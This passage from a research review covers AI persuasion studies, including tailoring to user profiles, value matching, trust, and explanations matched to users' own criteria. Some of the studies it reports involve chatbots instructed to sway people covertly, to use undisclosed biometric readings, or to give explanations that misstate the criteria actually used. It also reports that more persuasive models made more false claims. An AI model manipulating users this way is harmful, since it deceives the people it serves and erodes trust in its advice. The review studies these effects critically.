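If 80% of people are sorted correctly, the tailored campaign moves them by an average of 8.8 points. A better general argument reduces the gain from tailoring further. If a single message that makes both arguments moves everyone by 9 points, the tailored campaign must sort more than five people in six correctly to beat it, and even perfect profiles would add only 1 point. An AI in conversation can easily make both arguments and a couple of dozen others, so it may hit on the one a person responds to without knowing in advance which it is.

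### What information about the listener adds

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave GPT-4 demographic information about the people it debated, and it persuaded them more successfully than human debaters did. Yazan and colleagues note in their review of this work that personalisation helped with opinions that people held weakly or moderately, but not with strong ones. The comparison with human debaters also doesn't establish that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the demographic information than without it.

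In a 2025 study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, chatbots argued for a leading candidate in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish elections. According to Olejnik's technology blog, the conversations shifted voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do in surveys, and the effect shrank when the AI avoided factual claims. In three experiments, the chatbots tailored their answers to political preferences that participants had provided. When the researchers later compared strategies, personalisation was the one most strongly associated with larger shifts. But when they ran a fourth experiment in which some participants received answers that were not personalised, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

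The earlier pattern may be due to differences between participants rather than to tailoring. A chatbot can tailor its messages more closely to people who talk freely about their concerns, and those people may also be more open to changing their minds. Only an experiment that randomly assigns some participants to untailored messages can show whether the tailoring itself makes a difference.

Argyle and colleagues ran two such experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and another with 1,819 on the place of teachers' own political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's position in one of four ways:

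- a single generic message
- a single message customised to traits and beliefs the person had reported at the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it encouraged the person to find their own reasons to change.

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order. Instead, all four approaches moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither customisation nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

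A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), did find one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tailored the models in three ways. They put each person's initial rating and their written reasons for it into the model's instructions. They fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with those details and nine more facts, such as age, gender, ideology and party. They also trained a reward model, a second model that predicted which of several possible replies would persuade that person most.

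Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to a baseline effect of 8.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes to the AI usually mattered more:

| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
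| Picking replies with a reward model: open Llama models | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a reward model: commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between them to *post-training*, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The last row conflicts with Argyle and colleagues' finding that conversation added little. The *Science* study is the better guide to current chatbots because it was larger and used newer models, but it isn't clear why the findings differ.

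The effect of tailoring is small but probably real. A gain of 0.43 points is about 5% of the baseline, which could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people. The small gain also suggests that people's responses to political arguments differ less than the insulation example implies. If the best argument for one person is usually a good argument for the next, using each person's profile to choose arguments would make them only slightly more persuasive.

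### Did researchers tailor to the wrong traits?

Teeny and Matz had objected to studies like these in *We Need to Understand "When" Not "If" Generative AI Can Enhance Personalized Persuasion* (2024). They argued that fitting a message to someone's demographics or opinions shouldn't help if those things matter little to the person. A 41-year-old nurse who seldom thinks about her age has no reason to prefer an argument designed for people in their forties. They recommended tailoring to richer characteristics, such as personality traits or moral foundations.

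This is a fair criticism of the demographic data. It applies less to the part of the *Science* study in which the model read each person's own reasons for their opinion, since those reasons ought to reveal something the person cares about. The researchers also tested moral reframing as one of eight strategies for the model, and it did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But they didn't list a values questionnaire among the data they gave their models, so a model using moral reframing would have had to infer a person's values from other clues.

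In November 2024, Crabtree and colleagues measured the moral concerns of 2,877 Americans with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, then randomly assigned about half of them to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o for roughly six exchanges. They instructed the chatbot to find common ground and argue from each person's strongest moral concern. It might tell someone who put authority first that leading medical organisations had issued guidelines supporting transgender healthcare, and someone who put purity first that many faith traditions teach the dignity of every person.

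The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 4 points out of 100 after statistical adjustment. They also increased support for transgender rights and willingness to take actions such as signing a petition. But the control group had no conversation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from matching people's values. In an exploratory analysis of the transcripts, conversations that followed a person's moral concerns more closely were associated with larger immediate effects. This is the same kind of evidence that made personalisation look best in Lin and colleagues' first three experiments.

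A week later, the gain in warmth had fallen to about 1.7 points, which could have been due to chance, and the gain in willingness to act had almost disappeared. The estimated effect on attitudes to rights hardly changed, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero because fewer than half the participants had returned. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that the gain in willingness to act faded, but it doesn't show whether the change in attitudes did.

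Teeny and Matz could therefore still be right about values. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's values, have an AI argue from those values, and compare how persuasive it is with how persuasive the same AI is when it makes its best general argument. None of these conversational experiments did that.

### An experiment in which the untailored assistant persuaded most

Yazan and colleagues included an untailored assistant in their flood-barrier experiment, but they tested contextualisation, not value matching. Participants in the UK read that experts had recommended setting aside a budget for the risks of a fictional city's flood barriers, which would leave less money for other public services. They said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

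Participants then asked questions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4. Its instructions were to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, without openly disagreeing with them or recommending a decision. Afterwards, participants answered the same two questions again.

Each answer from the assistant had a one-sentence reply, three bullet points and a closing line that encouraged the person to re-evaluate the budget. The contextualised version also said it would explain the matter through the person's background, then gave its analogies. The warm version opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. There were four assistants, which had both features, either one or neither, and each talked to 100 to 103 people.

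| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Share of initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not contextualised | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, contextualised | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not contextualised | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, contextualised | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts most. After adjustment for personality and experience with AI, adding contextualisation alone reduced its effect by 7.6 points, and adding warmth alone reduced it by 7.7. Adding both reduced it by only 3.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

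The evidence that contextualisation failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The 7.6-point loss has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 14.2, and contextualisation made no clear difference when results were averaged over the warm and neutral assistants.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations that they did not test. The contextualised answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words added no information about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. Dilution can't fully explain the result, though, because contextualisation added just as many words to the warm assistant's answers without making it less persuasive. References to someone's hobbies may suit a chatty assistant but seem odd from a neutral one. The tailoring may also have looked like a sales technique. Participants who got the contextualised assistants knew in advance that the assistant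 would use their background, and the assistant then announced this.

After the conversation, 57% of people who had first approved the budget rejected it, whereas only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it. Unlike the changes in confidence, these rates did not differ detectably between the four assistants, perhaps because a difference of a few points in confidence is too small to change many yes-or-no decisions.

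Because the scenario had no correct answer, the switches show that the assistant influenced people, but not whether they decided better or worse. Participants also had nothing at stake and knew nothing about the city beforehand, which probably made them easier to influence than the saver would be with her own £10,000.

### Tailoring that people don't know about

Wei and colleagues tested a form of tailoring that participants had little chance of noticing. In a November 2026 study, they gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the sensor readings after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the readings. The researchers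 told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the readings and 2.33 when it did not. After the disclosure, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, but the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. Over the whole session, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. The researchers found no clear sign that this effect on opinions shrank after the disclosure, although a study this small could easily have missed a decrease. One participant who knew about the sensing still couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

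These effects look much larger than those in the political studies, but they may have little to do with the readings. The chatbot that received the readings was also told to adapt, and it argued in a different style. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the other chatbot's. A chatbot that makes more statements and asks fewer questions might be more persuasive even without data on a person's pulse. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's readings.

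The general argument in this study was also weak, because the chatbot had to keep each reply to two sentences. As the insulation example shows, tailoring can help more when the general argument is weak.

### How strong a general argument already is

Without those limits, current models can argue very effectively with no profile of the listener. Some of the *Science* study's researchers later tested AI models against skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, the researchers told the AI models to persuade by providing information, a strategy that doesn't require a profile.

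The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the AI moved people by about 14 points, the debaters by 8.3, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7.

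Coaching narrowed the gap only slightly. Forty-three of the debaters returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers matched it to the debaters by limiting its messages to about 50 words and delaying each one by a minute and a half. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

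The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim may persuade a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list may also be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, in which case making many claims would have much of the same effect as tailoring.

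The contest also provides weak evidence against appealing to a person's values. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The evidence is weak because the persuaders chose their own approach and the category mixes several techniques.

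All of these conversations involved some tailoring, because a chatbot that answers a person's objections is adapting to that person, even if it knew nothing about them at the start. The experiments suggest that having a profile in advance adds little to what an AI can learn during the conversation.

### More persuasive, less accurate

A persuader that relies on making many claims can be harmful if many of them are false. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings closely matched professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

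The instruction to use facts and evidence made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Combining the most persuasive options would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points, with 16% of claims inaccurate.

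The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of true ones that support its case.

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may also be avoidable. Training Llama models on a selection of persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without detectably changing how persuasive they were. Likewise, when Costello and colleagues told an AI to use only truthful arguments, it remained about as effective at arguing against conspiracy theories.

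People in these conversations are unlikely to notice when claims are false. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In terms of the accuracy model, making an AI more persuasive can increase how often people accept what it tells them while reducing how often the AI is right.

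### Do these effects occur outside experiments?

No one has shown that conversational AI has changed public opinion anywhere near as much as these results might suggest. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs many of the researchers who worked on both Hackenburg studies, says the real-world effects are uncertain.

The main obstacle is getting people's attention. The conversations in the contest lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid for their time. Few voters would spend that long discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. Comparisons with advertising have the same problem. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a survey can hold people's attention for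 both chats and advertisements, whereas a campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who would never open a chat.

Still, payment doesn't fully explain why people kept talking. Participants in the *Science* study could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven.

The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the contest again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Under the elaboration likelihood model, the AI's effect should have faded especially quickly if its long, rapid messages had left people too little time to think.

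Earlier research that the team cites found that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act. For a final experiment on charitable giving, the researchers therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to focus on what a donation would achieve. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by less than 7 pence. The sums were small, and neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 to divide.

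These are good reasons to doubt that a few chatbot conversations will swing an election, but weaker reasons to doubt that a chatbot can influence someone who comes to it for advice. The saver started the conversation herself, so nobody has to compete for her attention. If she buys a fund that afternoon, the firm earns its commission even if she no longer finds the argument convincing ten months later.

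## Do people trust an AI more when it shares their values?

A saver deciding how much to trust a chatbot's advice can't easily tell how well it compares funds or whom it works for, but she can tell whether it seems to care about the same things she does. People tend to trust an AI more when they feel that it shares their values. Researchers have found it harder to show that matching a person's values produces this feeling, or that the extra trust changes what people do.

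### An old finding about people

The idea comes from research on trust in people and institutions. Siegrist and colleagues argued that people trust an agency when they feel it shares their goals, values and opinions. A later study found this pattern in Colorado residents' views of a US government department's approach to wildfires. Shared values are a sensible basis for judging someone whose work you can't check, because a person who wants what you want is more likely to choose as you would.

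*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) tested whether people trust an artificial agent more when it shares their values. The study predates today's chatbots. The researchers asked 89 people, recruited through university mailing lists, to imagine entering a building to rescue a hostage. Each participant filled in Schwartz's questionnaire and then got advice from five agents. The first agent promoted the participant's two highest-ranked values, the second promoted the next two, and so on down to the lowest pair. All five gave the same warning about gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then each added advice that reflected the values it promoted. For example, an agent that promoted security and self-direction told participants to hand the kidnapper to the police but let them choose their own equipment.

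The matching didn't work as planned. Participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first, so the researchers dropped the five categories and compared each person's ratings of similarity and trust. The correlation was 0.46, and more than 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had ranked highest on both. But someone who just liked an agent's advice would probably have rated it highly on both, so the study shows that perceived similarity and trust go together, not that giving an agent a person's values makes that person trust it.

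A chatbot would match a person's values less accurately if it had to guess them. When Yun and colleagues had a model infer values from chats, it tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition.

Shared values may also matter less when little is at stake. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used simulations in which a simulated human lost trust in a robot with different values when the danger was high but kept trusting it when the danger was low. Trust could also be low when the two had the same values. If both were extremely cautious, the robot's caution often looked excessive because taking a risk would have brought better short-term results. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro, 2025) found that language models playing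 characters with similar values rated each other as more trustworthy, but that is evidence about models rather than their users.

### Agreeing with someone's opinion

There is better evidence that agreement on opinions causes trust. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich with GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal and to act like an extrovert or an introvert.

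People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion, and also found it warmer, more competent and more persuasive. The effect on trust was modest (correlations of about 0.25 to 0.3). Matching people's personalities didn't help, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. People can share an opinion without sharing the value behind it, since one person may want higher taxes on the rich out of fairness and another out of fear of unrest. Still, the result suggests that agreement alone can earn some trust, which may partly explain the appeal of models that flatter their users.

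People rated the models that agreed with them as more persuasive, but their opinions moved more after talking to a model that disagreed. Part of this difference may be a statistical artefact. People who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, and that counts as movement towards a model that disagreed with them.

An AI that disagrees with someone more often also has more chances to change their decisions. *How does value similarity affect human reliance* (2023) reports that an AI with ethical values unlike the participants' own had more overall effect on their decisions than an AI with similar values. But when the AI disagreed with them, participants were more likely to switch if its values were similar to theirs. Suppose the dissimilar AI disagrees with someone on 50 out of 100 decisions and changes their mind on 10, while the similar AI disagrees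 on 20 and changes their mind on 6. The dissimilar AI changes more decisions, even though it succeeds in 20% of its disagreements and the similar AI succeeds in 30%.

### Matching the decision, the reasons or both

Park and colleagues compared decision alignment with reason alignment. In their example, a parent who puts family first asks whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. An adviser that matches the parent's values in both its decision and its reasons recommends keeping the time because being present is how the parent cares for the children. An adviser that matches only in its decision also recommends keeping the time, but because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. An adviser that matches only in its reasons recommends the promotion because the extra money will help the parent care for the children.

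The experiment used eight other dilemmas and went as follows:

1. The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in the 21-item values questionnaire. Their scores determined what three bots, one of each kind, would tell them.
2. For each dilemma, participants read the three replies side by side and picked the bot they would want to ask about a decision like that.
3. Participants then considered new tasks, without seeing what any bot would say about them. For six tasks, such as apologising to a friend or dividing $1,000 between charities, they picked a bot to consult and a bot to act for them. For five messages from friends who wanted advice, they picked a bot to draft a reply. They could also turn down all three.

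In the second step, participants picked the bot that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the fully matched bot 31% and the bot that matched only their decision 29%. On the new tasks, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the reasons-only bot towards the fully matched one, though no bot was clearly the favourite. Participants turned down every bot in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about acting.

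Park and colleagues suggest that people who want advice may value an alternative that appeals to what they care about, while people handing over a task may pay more attention to the decision the AI would make. That is plausible, but the 40% figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Two of the three bots always recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, so participants who liked that option were split between those two bots, which together got 60% of the choices. Participants might have picked the recommendation they preferred and paid little attention to the reasons.

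Comparing the two bots that made the same recommendation supports this reading. The bot that matched both the decision and the reasons scored only about 2 points higher than the one that matched just the decision, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no fourth bot that matched neither, so it couldn't test whether reasons matter when the bot makes the opposite recommendation. The reasons may also have been hard to tell apart. When other people compared pairs of replies that made the same recommendation, they rated the difference between the reasons at about 3 out of 5.

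Participants may also have liked getting a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. Of the 121 participants, 107 ranked concern for others above success and power. In half of the dilemmas, the reasons-only bot therefore usually told them to do the more self-interested thing for an unselfish reason. For example, it might tell them to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could push for better conduct from the inside. Participants preferred this bot more strongly in these dilemmas. Nobody asked them what they would have done themselves, so the bot's advice may often have matched their own choice even when it conflicted with their questionnaire answers.

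Of the 95 participants who explained their choice of favourite bot, 31 said it matched their own thinking, values or choices. Nine of these 31 had chosen the fully matched bot, 12 the one that matched only the decision, and 10 the one that matched only the reasons. As in the hostage scenario, a match on the questionnaire poorly predicted which agent people felt was like them.

The rise in refusals is more convincing. The questions about consulting and acting used the same six tasks, so the 26-point gap between them is probably due to how much control the bot would have. All the tasks were hypothetical, though, and people might be more or less cautious with a real apology or real money.

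People who scored much higher on one of the competing values than on the other were also more likely to refuse to let an AI write for them. Park and colleagues found that the third of participants with the largest gaps between the two scores refused in 41% of their choices about drafting, compared with 16% for the third with the smallest gaps. Yet the people with the largest gaps should be the easiest to build a value-matched AI for, because their priorities are so clear.

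### Telling people what an AI values

In the writing experiment reported in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), showing people an AI's values seems to have made them rely on it less. If shared values increase trust, the opposite might be expected among people who agree with the AI's values.

The 149 participants, about half from India and half from the US, each wrote two short pieces on topics such as a favourite food or a request to their boss for leave. GPT-4o suggested completions for their sentences as they typed. Some participants first saw bar charts of "the AI's values". The researchers had made these charts by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey. The table shows how much of the final text came from the AI.

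| Before writing | India | US |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a survey about their own values | 51% | 22% |
| Saw the AI's values | 36% | 11% |
| Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values | 41% | 20% |
| Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values beside their own | 48% | 18% |

The paper prints 38% for the last Indian figure, but both the reduction it reports for that group and its overall average for India imply 48%.

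With the two countries combined, reliance was significantly lower only among people who saw the AI's values without answering the survey first. The AI wrote 24% of their text, compared with 36% in the group that saw no AI values. They also added more personal detail, such as what their mother used to cook. GPT-4o has no access to such details, so the lower reliance looks like an improvement. Average reliance was lower in both countries, but the breakdown by country was exploratory, with only about 20 people per group in each country.

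Even the main result is uncertain. The group that saw no AI values answered the survey about their own values before writing, while the group with the clear reduction answered it afterwards, so the groups differed in survey timing as well as in whether they saw the AI's values. In the fairer comparison, where both groups took the survey first and only one then saw the AI's values, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. The analysis also appears to have treated each person's two essays as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

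If the effect is real, it may have little to do with the particular values in the charts. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on those values, so the charts may simply have reminded people that the AI has leanings. Among people who saw the charts, those whose values differed more from the AI's did rely on it less. But that analysis didn't adjust for country, and Indian participants relied on the AI far more than Americans did.

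### Shared values in real arguments

People can also reveal their values through their arguments. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The posts date from 2013 to 2015, so the persuaders were people. The researchers used a language model to label which of 19 values each person endorsed or opposed.

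By the end of a conversation, commenters who had won a delta for persuading a poster were closer to that poster in expressed values than commenters who had not. Each standard deviation increase in this final gap was associated with about 32% lower odds of success. The gap in the opening exchange made no clear difference. Commenters also did slightly better with posters whose values resembled those the commenters had expressed in other threads, with the odds falling about 8% for each standard deviation of difference.

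Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret this to mean that successful commenters gradually bring out values that matter to the other person. The correlation can't establish that, because persuasion might have produced the shared values instead. A poster who is being persuaded by an argument about fairness is likely to write more about fairness, and the final score includes the poster's words as well as the commenter's.

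The successful conversations were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments compared with 2.6. A longer exchange gives both people more chances to endorse the same value, and the scoring method usually keeps an endorsement once made. Long conversations could therefore look more aligned for reasons unrelated to persuasion, and the analysis didn't control for length. A commenter's patience and politeness might also cause both the agreement and the delta. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some persuaders to argue from the other person's values.

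### Why trust and behaviour can come apart

Even if sharing someone's values increases their trust, they may act no differently. Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, looked at both trust and behaviour in an experiment on charitable giving, though they varied a chatbot's tone rather than its values. The GPT-4o chatbot spent three minutes asking each of 344 people to support a fictional wildlife charity, in either an optimistic or a pessimistic tone. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

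People trusted the optimistic chatbot more and saw it as more competent, more benevolent and less risky. Donations averaged €5.42 with the optimistic chatbot and €4.82 with the pessimistic one, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the optimistic tone's true effect was between a €0.17 decrease and a €1.37 increase. The tone may have increased donations by an amount the experiment was too small to detect, especially since its effect on trust was also small.

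Before the chat, some participants in the same experiment saw a picture of a polar bear and her cubs in either a happy or a distressing scene. People who saw no picture gave the most and those who saw the distressing one gave the least, but the pictures had no detectable effect on trust in the chatbot.

Trust is only one influence on what someone does. A person may believe a charity's chatbot but prefer to give to a hospital, or may give because they love polar bears, whatever they think of the chatbot. Trust ratings also combine several judgments. When Genç and colleagues considered general trust, competence, benevolence and risk together, only perceived competence predicted donations, with each extra point predicting about €1.10 more. Similarly, *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) describes a study by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in agents that looked more human,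 but did not trust their advice more during the task.

### What would justify trust?

Whether people trust an AI is separate from whether they should. Trust involves expecting an adviser to be competent and well-intentioned, so only evidence of both justifies it.

Suppose a competent chatbot that works in the saver's interest picks the right fund for her 95% of the time, while one that always promotes the fund with the commission is right 50% of the time. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, she should expect good advice 72.5% of the time. If the first kind were always right, that would rise only to 75%. Evidence that makes her 90% sure the chatbot works in her interest would raise it to 90.5%. The chatbot also has to be competent, because always following a well-meaning chatbot that is less accurate than she is would leave her worse off than choosing for herself.

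She can get some evidence of competence by asking questions whose answers she can look up, such as what each fund charges. Evidence of interest alignment is harder to find, because an operator can easily make an AI claim to share her values. A chart of the AI's values, like the one in the writing experiment, wouldn't help much, because a model can produce statements that nature matters while following an instruction to sell the broad fund.

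Reasons that match her values are weak evidence as well. To build their bots, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.5 use each of the two competing values to argue for each side of every dilemma. Human readers recognised the intended value in 92% of the replies that used it to defend the option it normally supports, and in 88% of those that used it to defend the option it normally counts against. A model that can do this can find an environmental argument for either fund.

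Advice that costs the operator money is better evidence that a chatbot works in the user's interest. Suppose the saver knows that only the broad fund pays a commission and thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot works in her interest. Suppose also that a chatbot working in savers' interest would recommend the green fund to half of them, while one working for the commission would recommend it to only 5%. If the chatbot recommends the green fund to her, she should become about 91% confident that it works in her interest. But she has to know which fund pays the operator, and a patient operator could give up a small commission now to win her trust before a larger sale.

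She could also check whether her values affect the recommendation or only the explanation. With the chatbot's memory turned off, she could ask about the two funds twice, once as someone who puts the environment first and once as someone who cares only about returns. If the chatbot recommends the broad fund both times and changes only the argument, it may have used her values just to sell her the fund. She should then ask why that fund is better for someone who wants to avoid oil companies, since there could be a good answer. If the recommendation changes, her values did affect the choice, but the operator might earn a commission on both funds, and she might be better off buying neither.

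## Do explanations that match a person's own criteria change what that person decides?

An AI can influence people's decisions by changing only the reasons it gives for its answers. In two of the three tasks in a 2026 experiment, participants agreed with an AI more often when its explanations appeared to use the same criteria they did, even though its predictions were identical. The experiment doesn't show whether their decisions improved. Studies that did measure accuracy suggest that much of the extra agreement explanations produce can be with wrong predictions.

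### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

A *criterion* is a feature that someone uses to make a judgment, such as education when guessing a person's income. It isn't quite the same as a value, since you can believe that older people earn more without caring about age. But matching criteria works much like reason alignment, because the AI defends its answer using the person's own criteria, whatever the answer is.

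Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, began by having participants make predictions without any AI. From these answers, they estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature. In the main part of the experiment, participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final one. The researchers built each explanation from a mixture of two sets of weights:

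weights shown = α × user's weights + (1 − α) × AI's weights

When α is 0, the explanation gives the AI's own criteria. When α is 1, it gives only the user's.

Suppose the task is to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The AI relies mostly on education, while the participant relies mostly on age. These invented weights show what the participant would see:

| Feature | AI's own weights (α = 0) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | User's own weights (α = 1) |
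|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Working hours | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.60 |

Suppose also that each feature gets a score from 0 to 1, and that the AI predicts an income above $50,000 if the weighted total is more than 0.5. A 55-year-old graduate who works average hours scores 1 for education, 0.5 for hours and 1 for age. The total is 0.85 with both the AI's own weights and the weights shown at α = 0.75. The participant could redo the sum and find no error, even though the explanation gives age as the main reason and the AI hardly used age.

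### More agreement in two tasks out of three

In the main part of the experiment, each of the 167 participants made 50 decisions, ten at each of the five levels of α. They learned about the adjustment only afterwards.

In the income-guessing task, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher than when they saw the AI's own criteria. When they predicted whether someone would like a second date, agreement rose at those levels and also at α = 0.25, where the AI's own criteria still made up three quarters of the mixture. Matching also made participants more alike in how susceptible they were to the AI's advice.

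The third task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Matched explanations did not significantly change participants' agreement with the AI, but participants trusted it more and were more satisfied with it. Yang and colleagues attribute the stable decisions to caution when the stakes are high. That may be right, but the experiment had only one high-stakes task, which also differed from the others in subject, and the answers did not affect any defendant's freedom.

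Yang and Baba had seen a similar pattern in an earlier study of tone, *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025). Participants saw AI explanations in a neutral tone and then in another, such as formal, humorous or authoritative. The tone affected how far people agreed with one side of controversial questions, such as whether children should have homework. For film recommendations and predictions of reoffending, it mattered only for some kinds of people. Older participants were more easily influenced, and highly extroverted participants' opinions of the explanations didn't always match their decisions.

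In presenting their study, Yang and colleagues gave agreement as their only objective measure and reported no accuracy figures. The AI's predictions stayed the same and the level of α was random, so the explanations must have caused the higher agreement. But higher agreement doesn't show whether people made better decisions.

Agreeing with an AI more often makes people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. If agreement on two-option questions rises by 6 percentage points overall, accuracy could change by anywhere from -6 to +6 points. If the AI is right 75% of the time and agreement rises equally on its right and wrong answers, accuracy rises by 3 points.

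There is little reason to expect matched explanations to do better than this. They mostly repeat participants' own criteria, which tells them nothing new about whether the AI is right. They may even do worse, because they can leave out information that might have helped someone spot a mistake, such as the fact that the AI barely considered age.

### What happens to accuracy

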